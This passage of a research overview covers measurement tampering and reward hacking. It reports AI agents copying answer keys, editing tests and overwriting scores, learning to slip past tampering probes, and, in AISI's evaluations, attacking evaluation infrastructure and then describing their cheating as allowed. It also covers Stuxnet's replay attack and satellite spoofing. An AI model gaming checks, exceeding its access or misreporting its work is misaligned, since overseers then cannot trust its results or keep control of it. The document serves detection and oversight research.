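| Protein design | reading a colleague's designs | no |
| Business documents | reading a competitor's document | yes |
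| Board games | asking a game engine for moves | yes, by editing game files |
| Probability estimates | shifting towards the user's view | no |
| Software engineering | looking up the existing fix | yes |

When an agent copies an answer key, the grader correctly reads a matching answer, but the match is not evidence of the agent's ability. Phan and colleagues do not report a separate rate for tampering with the assessment, so none of their figures measures input tampering. Their results show that many agents will break an obvious expectation to get a better result, which makes tampering more plausible where it is the easiest route.

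The rates depend heavily on the setup. Adding "Don't cheat!" to the prompt reduced GPT-6 Astra's average score from 47 to 3 per cent, but Gemini 3.8 Flash's only from 75 to 59. Muse Spark 1.3's rate rose from 42 to 97 per cent when it ran in a general-purpose harness (the software that connects a model to its tools) instead of its maker's own. Agents that said they suspected a test of their honesty cheated in 75 per cent of episodes, compared with 62 per cent for the rest.

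In several tasks, honest work could not pass the check. The jigsaw puzzles had about a thousand pieces, but the checker accepted only a planted eight-digit number and rejected the correct count. This makes copying easy to identify, since nobody would reach that number by counting. It also means the benchmark measures what agents do after repeated failure, and they might cheat less on tasks they can complete.

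### Agents that rewrite their own tests

Some agents improve themselves by editing their own harness, which can include the code that tests them and records their scores. In *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026) looked for improper edits in published runs of five systems. In their opening illustration, two lines hidden in a larger change overwrite the measured accuracy with 1.0 before saving it.

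Nobody had labelled the real edits as honest or improper. To test possible auditors, Wang and colleagues therefore planted improper edits in recorded changes, each matched with a harmless edit at the same place. The model they chose as auditor, GPT 5.6 Luna, found 74.9 per cent of the improper edits and wrongly flagged 6.3 per cent of the harmless ones. They then ran it on the real changes:

| System | Rounds of changes with at least one finding | Most common place for findings |
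|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% | running the agent |
| HyperAgents | 73.6% | evaluation |
| DGM | 63.1% | recording results (a notable share, 30%) |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% | running the agent |
| AFlow | 18.3% | evaluation |

ScientistOne is a borderline case because it edits its workspace but not its own harness. In HyperAgents and DGM, some findings from the first ten rounds remained in the best agent at the end of runs of 80 to 100 rounds. The final best agents had an average of 5.2 findings in HyperAgents and 3.5 in DGM.

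These figures combine different kinds of tampering. Changing how a test computes a score is reward-function tampering, overwriting a saved score falsifies the result afterwards, and feeding the test false data would be input tampering. Wang and colleagues classify edits by their function and by the rule they break, so their categories do not give a rate for input tampering. The breakdown by function is also uncertain, because the auditor assigned the right function to only 40 per cent of the planted edits, with missed edits counted as wrong. Their definition of tampering ignores intent and whether the edit helped the agent, so a careless bug can count.

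False alarms could make the headline rates too high, and missed improper edits could make them too low. If a round contains ten harmless edits and the auditor flags each with an independent probability of 6.3 per cent, it will flag at least one about 48 per cent of the time. Ordinary edits probably cause fewer false alarms than the planted ones, which Wang and colleagues designed to resemble tampering. The auditor missed a quarter of the improper edits even in the test.

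### Counting without the hidden state

In the earlier experiments, researchers could count cases of tampering because they used simulators or planted files. REALab recorded what the program had written to the blocks, Metoyer's grid recorded whether the door was open, and Phan and colleagues knew which files contained the answers. The audit of real runs had no such record, so Wang and colleagues measured their detector's accuracy on planted edits and inspected a sample of its findings by hand.

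Suppose such a detector flags 100 of 1,000 real edits. If it performs as it did in the test, about 54 of the 1,000 are improper. If it catches only a quarter of the improper edits that agents actually make, about 198 are improper. If it flags improper edits no more often than harmless ones, the number of flags gives no information about how many edits are improper. Inspecting the flagged edits can show how many are false alarms, but to learn how many improper edits the detector misses, someone also has to determine which edits in a sample of those it passed are improper.

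Uesato and colleagues showed that a tampering detector can become much less accurate once an agent trains against it. They trained a network on labelled runs to recognise tampering, and it caught all the tampering by a separate agent. They then trained a new agent with a penalty for suspected tampering, and ended the episode whenever the detector's estimated probability of tampering exceeded 50 per cent. The new agent learned to nudge both blocks a little at a time, and it tampered without setting off the detector in 46 per cent of episodes. The researchers could calculate this figure only because the simulator held the true reward.

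## Experiments on detecting tampering from a model's internal states

Uesato and colleagues trained their tampering detector on runs already labelled as tampering. An owner has no such labels for the runs that matter most, because well-forged readings look like success. In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023), Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues at Redwood Research tested whether forged readings can be detected from a language model's internal states without those labels. When every measurement shows success, they call the case a *real positive* if the outcome occurred and a *fake positive* if it did not.

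### A diamond in a Python list

Each example in their first dataset is a short Python program. It creates a vault, which is a list containing one Diamond object, and then runs some code written for a "protector" and some for a "robber". Three print statements then measure the vault by printing the shine of its shiniest item, the hardness of its hardest item, and its contents as text, which should include the word "Diamond".

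In one fake positive, the protector overwrites two methods, so that the one reporting shine always returns 5, the value for a diamond, and the one describing the contents always lists a diamond. It also adds a rock as hard as a diamond. The robber then removes the diamond, but all three measurements still show success. In one real positive, the protector adds a piece of shiny glass, and the robber takes the glass and leaves the diamond.

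The code differs between the two cases, even though the readings are the same. Roger and colleagues train a language model to predict the readings from the code alone. To do this well, the model may have to work out whether the diamond is still in the list. If so, its internal states would contain the answer.

The researchers wrote 29 "easy" templates for actions that never produce a fake positive, and 76 "hard" ones for actions that can. The *trusted set* has 5,000 programs built only from easy templates, so their readings are always right. The *untrusted set* has 20,000 programs built from both kinds. Of these, 40 per cent are real positives, 10 per cent are fake positives, 35 per cent have three negative readings and 15 per cent have mixed readings. A detection method may use the code, the readings and which set each program belongs to. It gets no label for whether the diamond is really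 there in an untrusted program.

This setup imitates a developer who first trains an AI on human demonstrations, which people understand well enough to rule out tampering, and then uses reinforcement learning, which may produce actions that nobody can follow. The other three datasets have the same structure:

| Dataset | Outcome | Measurements | Trusted examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vault | the Diamond object is in the list | shine, hardness and printed contents | programs from easy templates |
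| Generated stories | an AI in a story reaches its profit target | what an auditor would learn from the bank's website, a call to the bank and the transactions | simply written stories with fewer complications |
| Text properties | a text meets a certain condition | three kinds of content that an editor adds if it does | texts with a separate set of conditions |
| Function correctness | a function does what its description asks | results of 5 to 10 test cases | functions of at most four lines |

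In a fake positive from the stories, the AI forges the bank's website instead of making the money. In the text dataset, the editor adds similar content for some other reason. In the last dataset, a wrong function passes every test. For example, a function that should add two numbers doubles the first, and the only tests are 1 + 1 and 2 + 2.

### Scoring a detector

The score, called *AUROC*, is the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen real positive above a randomly chosen fake one. Suppose a detector assigns 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 to three real positives, and 0.6 and 0.3 to two fake ones. It ranks five of the six pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5. An AUROC below 0.5 means the detector tends to rank fakes higher.

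Roger and colleagues scored detectors on the vault after leaving out programs in which the diamond was there but at least one reading would have been positive without it. These programs resemble the night when the agent tapes up the photograph and the diamond happens to survive. With them left out, a high score doesn't show whether a detector responds to the diamond or to the tampering. The researchers accept this because either kind of detector could remove the incentive to tamper.

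### Methods that use no examples labelled as fake

The simplest method fine-tunes a model on the trusted set to predict whether all the readings will be positive. The readings and the diamond always agree in this set, so the model could learn to track the readings, like the human simulator, or the diamond, like the direct translator. A variation first trains the model to predict the readings in both sets. It then freezes the model and uses the trusted set to fit a *probe*, a simple classifier that takes the model's internal states as input.

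Roger and colleagues' other methods use the untrusted data in different ways:

- *Probing for inconsistent measurements* relies on failed tampering. If the hardness reading shows a diamond and the other two do not, something has interfered with the vault. The probe learns to tell such programs from trusted ones, in the hope that it will also recognise tampering that fools all three measurements.
- *Probing for unusual inputs*, which the paper calls dirtiness probing, trains a probe to tell trusted positives from untrusted positives. The untrusted group contains both real and fake positives, so this works only if the fake ones look more unusual to the model.
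- *Probing after concept erasure* removes the information about whether all readings are positive. It finds the direction n, of length 1, between the average internal state of untrusted programs with all readings positive and that of the rest. It replaces each internal state z with z − ⟨z, n⟩n, which has no component in that direction, and then fits a probe on the trusted set.
- *Exclusion fine-tuning* trains the model to predict each reading separately on all the data, but omits untrusted positives when training it to predict whether all readings are positive. The second prediction then has less opportunity to rely on signs of tampering and may rely on the diamond instead.

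As a ceiling, the researchers also trained probes and whole models on the true labels.

### Results on the four datasets

Four methods beat the simple baselines on the vault. The inconsistency probe scored 0.93, the probe for unusual inputs 0.91 and exclusion fine-tuning 0.89. Probing after concept erasure had a higher average score than exclusion fine-tuning, but its scores varied more between versions of the dataset. The paper is inconsistent about how close these results came to the ceiling. The researchers' summary, *Benchmarks for measurement tampering detection*, concludes that no method came close to matching training on true labels.

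An owner also needs a cut-off to act on a score. Roger and colleagues chose one without true labels by fitting two bell curves to the scores of all the successful-looking programs. They aimed to let through 5 per cent of fakes, and the inconsistency probe let through 3.8 per cent. Such a cut-off could still reject many real positives. If real and fake positives had bell-shaped scores of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.93 that passed 5 per cent of the fakes would reject about a third of the real positives.

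On the stories, the three probing methods that use untrusted data beat the baselines, but none came close to a probe trained on true labels, which was nearly perfect. Exclusion fine-tuning did poorly. Probes fitted only on the trusted set scored well below 0.5, so whatever distinguished success from failure in the simple stories tended to give the wrong answer in the complicated ones. On text properties, the inconsistency probe beat the baselines but was far below the ceiling.

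No method beat the simplest baselines on the function correctness dataset. The model predicted the test results poorly, with an AUROC of about 0.8. The idea behind the inconsistency probe also fails here, because a function that passes some tests and fails others usually just contains a mistake. Roger and colleagues could not tell whether the methods were at fault or the dataset was too unlike real tampering. A commenter on *Benchmarks for measurement tampering detection* doubted that anyone could build robust, redundant measurements for most of the important tasks people will want AI to do. If the commenter is right, the method that did best on three of the four datasets would have few uses.

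Two further tests on the vault give mixed evidence about whether the detectors generalise. The detectors did about as well on programs with action templates that were absent from training. But they also did about as well when the researchers replaced Python keywords and common words with random letters, which suggests that the models mostly relied on patterns in the generated data rather than knowledge of Python. Tampering that an AI devises itself may not contain similar patterns.

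### Two classifiers that disagree

More than one rule can fit the trusted examples, so Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, train two or more classifiers together. All of them must be right on the trusted examples. The method then finds the new, unlabelled examples where the classifiers already disagree most, and trains the classifiers to disagree more confidently on those. In the vault, one classifier might come to track the diamond and another the readings, since these differ on fake positives.

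The designer has to set a minimum rate of disagreement. With a minimum of 10 per cent and 1,000 new programs, for example, the method would train the classifiers to disagree on 100 of them. In tests on six image and text datasets, a minimum of 50 per cent worked well when the true rate was at least that high, but badly when it was lower. Someone also has to find out which classifier has the intended meaning, for instance by using a few true labels from the new examples.

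Daniels and colleagues report competitive results on Redwood's benchmark without using the untrusted measurements. Their method is an alternative to the 2023 ones when new readings are missing or worthless, but it does not make the earlier results obsolete.

### Models trained to give unreliable answers

Other researchers left out the measurements and tested whether a detector could tell when a model changes how it produces answers. They used *quirky* models, introduced by Alex Mallen and colleagues, which are fine-tuned to answer correctly when the prompt contains the name Alice and to follow a faulty rule when it contains the name Bob. The faulty rule sometimes gives the correct answer, but the model is still following it in those cases. The detector is trained only on Alice prompts and must then flag the Bob prompts.

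EleutherAI's *MAD research update* reported an average AUROC of 0.95 on this task with a simple anomaly detector. Johnston and colleagues, some of them from the same research group, suspected that detectors were just recognising the name. They replaced Alice and Bob with 16 names each and tested the detectors on names absent from their training data. In these later results, which replace the 0.95 figure, one standard detector's scores on Mistral 7B fell or stayed the same on every task except modular addition, and many fell by a lot.

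The trusted examples were easy questions with correct answers, and the test examples were hard questions of both kinds. The best detectors that had seen only trusted examples averaged 0.85 on Mistral 7B and 0.76 on Llama 3.1 8B, a more capable model. The results depended heavily on the task, as these averages over all the detectors show:

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 |
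| Multiplication | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Population of cities | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.49 | 0.53 |

Llama failed to learn the quirk on some tasks, so there was no quirk to detect. But detection was also close to chance on population and sentiment, where Llama did learn the quirks. Combining detectors may not help much, because most of those that used activations (the numbers inside the network) drew nearly the same distinctions, with correlations of 0.97 and 0.99 between pairs of methods.

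Johnston and colleagues also trained a truth probe to tell common misconceptions from correct statements. It averaged 0.64 on Mistral. On addition and multiplication it did no better than chance, even though Bob's rule gives wrong answers. The earlier work that inspired the probe was much more successful at detecting models with planted deceptive behaviour. One possible reason for the difference is that a model following Bob's rule doesn't represent its answer as false.

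The choice of clean examples can also mislead a detector. In one set of science questions, the correct answer was "true" for over 99 per cent of the easy questions and "false" for over 99 per cent of the hard ones. Detectors on Mistral averaged only 0.52 on this set. An owner who trains a detector on simple nights in the vault has the same problem, because a night with a skilled thief and no tampering may look as unfamiliar to the detector as a night with tampering.

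Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, also compare each new input with a small reference set, but they do it by sampling slightly different versions of the network's weights and measuring how strongly its behaviour on the new input is tied to its behaviour on the reference inputs. A weak link suggests that the network handles the new input by a different mechanism. They tested the method on *backdoors*, which are responses to a hidden trigger that an attacker plants in training. Across seven attacks on image models, it averaged 0.93 on a measure of defence effectiveness, against 0.83 for the next best method. It also improved on earlier methods for several kinds of backdoor in language models. This is progress on anomaly detection, but backdoors are also anomalies that people design, and these results do not show how the method would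 do on fake positives.

### Coding agents that change their tests

More recent experiments use cheating that a model carries out itself. For *HackTrace*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 173,561 attempts at programming problems by Qwen3-8B. In one version of the task, the model could edit the tests as well as its solution, and was told to make the program print "ALL PASS" by any means necessary. When it had a neutral prompt and could not edit the tests, it took shortcuts in only 0.9 per cent of attempts.

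Unlike the Redwood methods, these detectors learned from labelled examples of cheating. Another AI model provided most of the labels by examining the final files and the results of hidden tests. The main detector combined features of the final files with the model's internal states as it wrote the code, and reached an average AUROC of 0.997 when comparing attempts at the same problem. The file features alone gave 0.985, and the best detector using only the internal states from writing gave 0.987. Detectors that used the model's internal states as it reread its finished work scored between 0.990 and 0.998. Most of the evidence was therefore visible in the code, but internal states have the advantage that a detector can use them while the model is still writing.

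The choice of positive training examples made a much larger difference. An agent that deletes one failing test while another still fails has attempted to cheat without success. On problems with editable tests, detectors trained to recognise only successful cheating scored between 0.13 and 0.65 at recognising attempts, compared with 0.96 to 0.998 for detectors trained on all attempts. The detectors trained only on successes had learned to classify failed cheating as innocent. The comparison rests on only 333 successful cases in the test data, most of them from three problems, and the gap was smaller when the agent could not edit the tests. The result still supports Redwood's decision to use failed tampering as evidence.

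*Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) avoids labelling individual answers. It trains one version of a model on examples of cheating and another on ordinary instructions, then trains a classifier to tell their internal states apart. Jiang and colleagues point out that the classifier's training labels identify which version wrote an answer, not whether the answer cheats. The classifier could therefore pick up some unrelated difference between the versions, as earlier detectors picked up the names Alice and Bob.

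The high scores did not always hold for unfamiliar cheating. When Jiang and colleagues tested on kinds of cheating they had left out of training, detection scores stayed at 0.99 for tricks inside the solution, such as hard-coding the expected answers, but were only 0.76 to 0.82 for changes to the tests. In a different coding environment, one detector scored 0.917, while the one that had looked best on the original data scored 0.634. An owner could not have known which to choose without labelled examples of cheating from the new environment.

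### Training a model against the probe

Roger and colleagues used fixed datasets, so nothing in their experiments was trying to get past the detectors. Jiang and colleagues tested this by subtracting the detector's score from the agent's reward during reinforcement learning:

reward = R − λψ,

where R is 1 if the solution passes the visible tests and 0 otherwise, ψ is the detector's score between 0 and 1, and λ is the weight of the penalty. They fitted the detector before this training began. The table shows results on new problems, averaged over 16 training runs for each weight:

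| Penalty weight λ | Share of passing solutions that cheat | Attempts that pass honestly |
|---|---|---|
| no penalty | 81.6% | 8.2% |
| 0.5 | 81.3% | 9.5% |
| 1 | 29.8% | 23.1% |
| 10 | 2.7% | 27.4% |

Under this formula, a small penalty fails because a detected cheat can still earn more than an honest failure. With λ at 0.5, a successful cheat earns 0.5 even when the detector is certain of it, while an honest failure earns about 0. With λ at 10, the same cheat earns −9.

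The detector based on internal states remained accurate throughout this training. But when Jiang and colleagues used a detector based on word frequencies as the penalty, its AUROC on the agent's own passing solutions fell from 0.96 to 0.14. The agent had largely stopped writing comments in its cheating code, and cheating rose again to 46 per cent of passing solutions. The internal-state detector, which played no part in that training, still flagged 96 per cent of the cheating. Jiang and colleagues warn that longer training or a stronger model might defeat it too.

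*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) trained models to be less harmful or more honest, using probes on their internal states as the only training signal for that behaviour. Fixed probes failed quickly because the models shifted their internal states to the approved side of the probes' boundary and kept the unwanted behaviour. Updating the probes after every training step improved the behaviour itself, and a newly trained probe could still detect harmfulness or dishonesty about as well as before.

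Fixed probes may have fared differently in the two studies because the training methods differed. Jiang and colleagues gave the agent only a score for each finished attempt, so it had to find a way to evade the probe by trial and error. In the other study, the training algorithm calculated how to change the model's weights to lower the probe's score, which makes evasion much easier to find.

Updating the probes also requires examples with correct labels. People can label harmful answers and known falsehoods, and the researchers reused the same labelled examples at every update. If a perfect photograph covered the lens of a vault's camera, the owner could not label that case correctly and would have to rely on something like Redwood's inconsistency probe, which learns from failed forgeries. Neither study trained a model against a probe of that kind.

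## Recorded cases from industry, navigation and software

Researchers who run tampering experiments know what really happened because they built the test. Outside the laboratory, someone has to find out what happened, usually from a source that the tampering did not affect.

### Stuxnet

Stuxnet is malicious software that attacked Natanz, Iran's uranium enrichment plant. The plant's centrifuges are fast-spinning tubes that separate the isotopes in uranium gas, and they can break if the gas pressure or the speed gets too high. Langner (2013), in *To Kill a Centrifuge*, analysed the code and described two separate attacks:

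| | Pressure attack | Speed attack |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest evidence | a sample of the code from 2007 | 2009 |
| Intended effect | closes valves so that gas builds up in the centrifuges | speeds the centrifuges up by a third, and a month later slows them almost to a stop |
| Readings during the attack | a recording of normal operation | the last values from before the attack |
| Known damage | none confirmed | about 1,000 centrifuges replaced around that time, cause unproven |

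Stuxnet's first attack showed operators recorded readings. The second, which changed the centrifuges' speed, did not need a recording because the speed is normally constant. The software stopped the controller from updating its values, so any screen that displayed the speed would have kept showing the normal figure. Langner could not establish whether the plant had such a screen. He points out that most publications on Stuxnet wrongly describe the speed attack as using a recording. The popular account, in which operators watched recorded readings while a thousand centrifuges broke, combines the readings from the first attack with damage that analysts usually link to the second.

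*Stuxnet 0.5*, by McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues at the security company Symantec, also analyses the pressure attack. It reports that the software first waited for the plant to run steadily, which could take about 30 days and made the recording likely to look normal. The software then took 21 snapshots of the readings, one second apart, and replayed them during the attack. Control theorists study this method as the replay attack. The attack could last about two hours, so the same 21 seconds would have repeated some 340 times. Real readings usually contain noise, so a program that looked for exact repeats might have detected the replay.

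The attackers could forge the readings but could not hide broken centrifuges from the people replacing them. Langner argues that the attackers deliberately kept the damage low, because the plant's engineers were used to frequent failures but would have investigated a sudden mass breakdown. Zetter recounts in *An Unprecedented Look at Stuxnet, the World's First Digital Weapon* that inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) noticed in January 2010 that centrifuges were failing at an unprecedented rate. Neither the inspectors nor the Iranian technicians knew why. Five months later, a security firm in Belarus found the malicious files while investigating computers in Iran that kept crashing.

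Warrick (2011), in *Iran's Natanz Nuclear Facility Recovered Quickly from Stuxnet Cyberattack*, reported that United Nations inspectors' own surveillance cameras showed Iran dismantling more than a tenth of the plant's 9,000 centrifuges within six months. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, used the IAEA's quarterly reports to estimate that Iran replaced about 1,000. Officials told them that up to 10 per cent of the centrifuges failed in an ordinary year. At that rate, the 8,692 installed at the peak would lose about 430 in six months, less than half the estimated number replaced.

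Albright and colleagues considered Stuxnet a reasonable explanation for the centrifuge failures, but they could not rule out badly made parts or confirm that the plant used the kinds of motor controls the software checked for. The cameras and counts are good evidence that many centrifuges failed, and the code is good evidence of what the attackers meant the operators to see, but nobody has published a record of what was on the screens during the failures.

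### False positions at sea and in the air

A satellite navigation receiver calculates its position from the signals of several satellites. *Jamming* drowns out those signals so that the receiver cannot find its position, while *spoofing* replaces them with counterfeits that make it calculate a false one. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer, explains in Scientific American's *Why ships in the Strait of Hormuz can't trust their navigation screens* that a spoofer imitates all the satellites at once from a single antenna. Checking the satellites' signals against one another therefore does little to reveal the spoofing.

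After the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026, ships' screens in the Persian Gulf showed tankers circling over dry land and container ships drifting through a nuclear power plant. Experienced crews recognised these positions as false and steered by sight, radar and matching the shoreline. They had more trouble locating other ships, because each ship's radio beacon, the automatic identification system (AIS), broadcasts the position from that ship's satellite receiver to everyone nearby. A captain could therefore see hundreds of ships in the wrong places, in a strait 21 miles wide at its narrowest point.

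Some false tracks looked more plausible. Schuler (2026) reported in *Electronic Fog of War* that on 10 March, ships off the United Arab Emirates appeared to be sailing in straight lines towards the strait. The tracking company MarineTraffic compared the tracks with the ships' reported headings and other movements, and showed that the tracks were false. A ship usually gets its heading from a compass, which a false satellite signal does not affect.

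The maritime data company Windward counted more than 1,650 affected ships in the Gulf on 7 March 2026, compared with an average of 972 a day that it reported for four days in June 2025. Windward calls all of this jamming, although some of the ships appeared at false positions on land. In an advisory that Schuler cites, the Joint Maritime Information Center reported more than 600 disruptions in 24 hours, a total that includes weak signals as well as false positions.

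It is harder to show that a false position caused an accident. The container ship MSC Antonia ran aground in the Red Sea in May 2025. The tracking company Pole Star Global had a satellite image of the ship. Its analysis, published by the shipping news site gCaptain, attributed some broadcasts that placed the ship further south to probable interference. Inside GNSS's *MSC Antonia Grounding in the Red Sea Attributed to Suspected GNSS Spoofing* describes deliberate interference as the likely cause of the grounding, but notes that the ship's operator has not confirmed it.

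Spoofed satellite signals can also give aircraft a false position. Reports of spoofing rose by 193 per cent between 2023 and 2025, and reports of jamming by 67 per cent, according to the International Air Transport Association (IATA, 2026). A false position can set off a terrain warning when the aircraft is safe, or prevent one when it is in danger. Pilots may get no sign that the position is wrong. IATA's *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026) advises them to compare it with ground-based radio beacons, the aircraft's inertial system, which tracks its own motion, and what air traffic controllers see.

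The assessment also includes counts from onboard equipment, which do not depend on anyone filing a report. The equipment recorded 39.9 losses of satellite signal per 1,000 flights in 2023 and a provisional 57.1 in 2025, a rise of 43 per cent. This count can miss the most successful spoofing, because a receiver that accepts a counterfeit signal has not lost its signal. IATA is still developing a separate measure for spoofing.

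### Agents that cheat in their own evaluations

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether AI models can carry out cyberattacks. In each test, a model has to break into a simulated system and find a "flag", a hidden string of letters and numbers. A grader can check whether the flag is correct, but not how the model got it.

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from July 2026, reports that every model it examined for this behaviour tried to cheat at least sometimes, without being prompted to. The models searched the internet for solutions, attacked computers that were not part of the task and probed the evaluation software for the answer. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that there were five models and gives a rate of 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4. The rates include failed attempts. AISI's staff also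 read the transcripts behind its published capability results, and to the best of their knowledge no successful cheating remains in them.

In one case, AISI had set up a task wrongly, so it was impossible to solve. The model kept trying and eventually ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure, which set off a security alert. AISI found no damage or leak, but thinks the attempt could have succeeded against a less secure system.

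AISI found most of the cheating by having another AI model read the full record of each run. The models' own accounts were much less useful. When AISI asked them about their cheating, they called it wrong less than half the time and often presented it as allowed, possibly because they had misunderstood the rules. Their written reasoning often did not mention the cheating, though some models did consider whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead. The record of actions is better evidence than the models' accounts because AISI's systems produce it.

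Most of these acts, as in CHEATBENCH, get a correct answer by forbidden means without falsifying a reading. Hard-coding a test's expected answers is closer to the photograph in the vault, and so are the edits to test code that Wang and colleagues found. AISI notes that others have documented models hard-coding answers to programming tasks.

### Motive and access

Outsiders carried out the attacks on Natanz and on satellite navigation. The makers of Stuxnet wanted to damage centrifuges, and the false readings gave them time to do it. In aviation, IATA identifies armed forces as the main source of deliberate interference. Humphreys says that Russia began spoofing around President Putin's travels, probably to stop drones, and that Israel began spoofing as a defence against missiles. Many of the ships and aircraft affected are therefore bystanders, but others are targets. BIMCO's *Industry Guidance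 on the Safe Management of Vessel Transit* (2026) warns that attackers have placed fake ships near a vessel's course to make it turn or change speed.

An agent under evaluation can benefit from the reading itself, even if it isn't hostile to its owner. How strongly a model pursues the score seems to depend on its training. AISI found no clear relationship between a model's capability and how often it cheats, and suggests that training methods also matter.

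The cases also differ in the access that tampering requires. Stuxnet's makers used contractors' computers and USB drives to reach a plant with no internet connection. Langner argues that they must also have tested the software on a working copy of the plant's equipment. A spoofer can stay outside the ship but can forge only what arrives by radio, so the crew's view from the bridge is unaffected. An agent needs files, tools and often a network connection to do its job, so its developer has already given it much of the access it would need to tamper.

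The developer also has access to the agent. AISI can read a model's logs and rerun the same attack under different conditions, which a captain cannot do with a spoofer. Developers can also change how they train the model. These advantages help the overseer as long as the agent cannot alter the logs and does not behave better when it suspects a test.

### What case reports leave out

Each case here became known because the forgery was imperfect or because another source contradicted it. Flawless tampering would go unreported. Someone submitted the 2007 sample of Stuxnet to a public malware-scanning service, but no security company understood it at the time. Langner thinks the pressure attack might never have been discovered if the attackers had not later released a much less stealthy version. McDonald and colleagues know of other versions that nobody has recovered.

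A crew will notice if its ship appears to be at an airport, but may not notice a 200-metre error in its position. The recorded cases therefore probably make tampering look cruder than it is, and they do not show that tampering is usually detected.

Trends in reports have a similar weakness, because they depend on how many people notice and report a problem. If pilots reported 40 per cent of spoofing incidents in 2023 and 80 per cent in 2025, a 193 per cent rise in reports would mean only a 47 per cent rise in incidents. India's government counted 1,951 cases of interference over two years, according to GPS World's *IATA sounds alarm over rising GNSS interference*, but it began collecting the data only when it required airlines to report such cases. Even for accidents, IATA found that states had completed only 63 per cent of the reports they owed for 2019 to 2023, ranging from 81 per cent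 in the Commonwealth of Independent States to 19 per cent in Africa.

AISI describes its rates as lower bounds. It estimated how often its monitor misses cheating by testing the monitor on examples that people had identified by hand, so the estimated miss rate would not include cheating that neither the reviewers nor the monitor could see.

Observers can also suspect tampering where there was none. The centrifuges at Natanz may have had bad parts, the MSC Antonia may have run aground for some other reason, and an AI monitor can flag an honest action.

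To estimate how often tampering happens, someone has to check the real outcome in randomly chosen cases, including those where nothing looks wrong. Suppose the owner of a vault opens it on 30 random mornings when the camera shows "diamond", and finds the diamond every time. If the diamond were missing on 10 per cent or more of such mornings, the chance of finding it all 30 times would be about 4 per cent or less, so it is probably missing on fewer than 10 per cent of them. The owner can conclude this without knowing how anyone might fool the camera, provided the agent cannot predict the inspections or fake what the owner finds inside.
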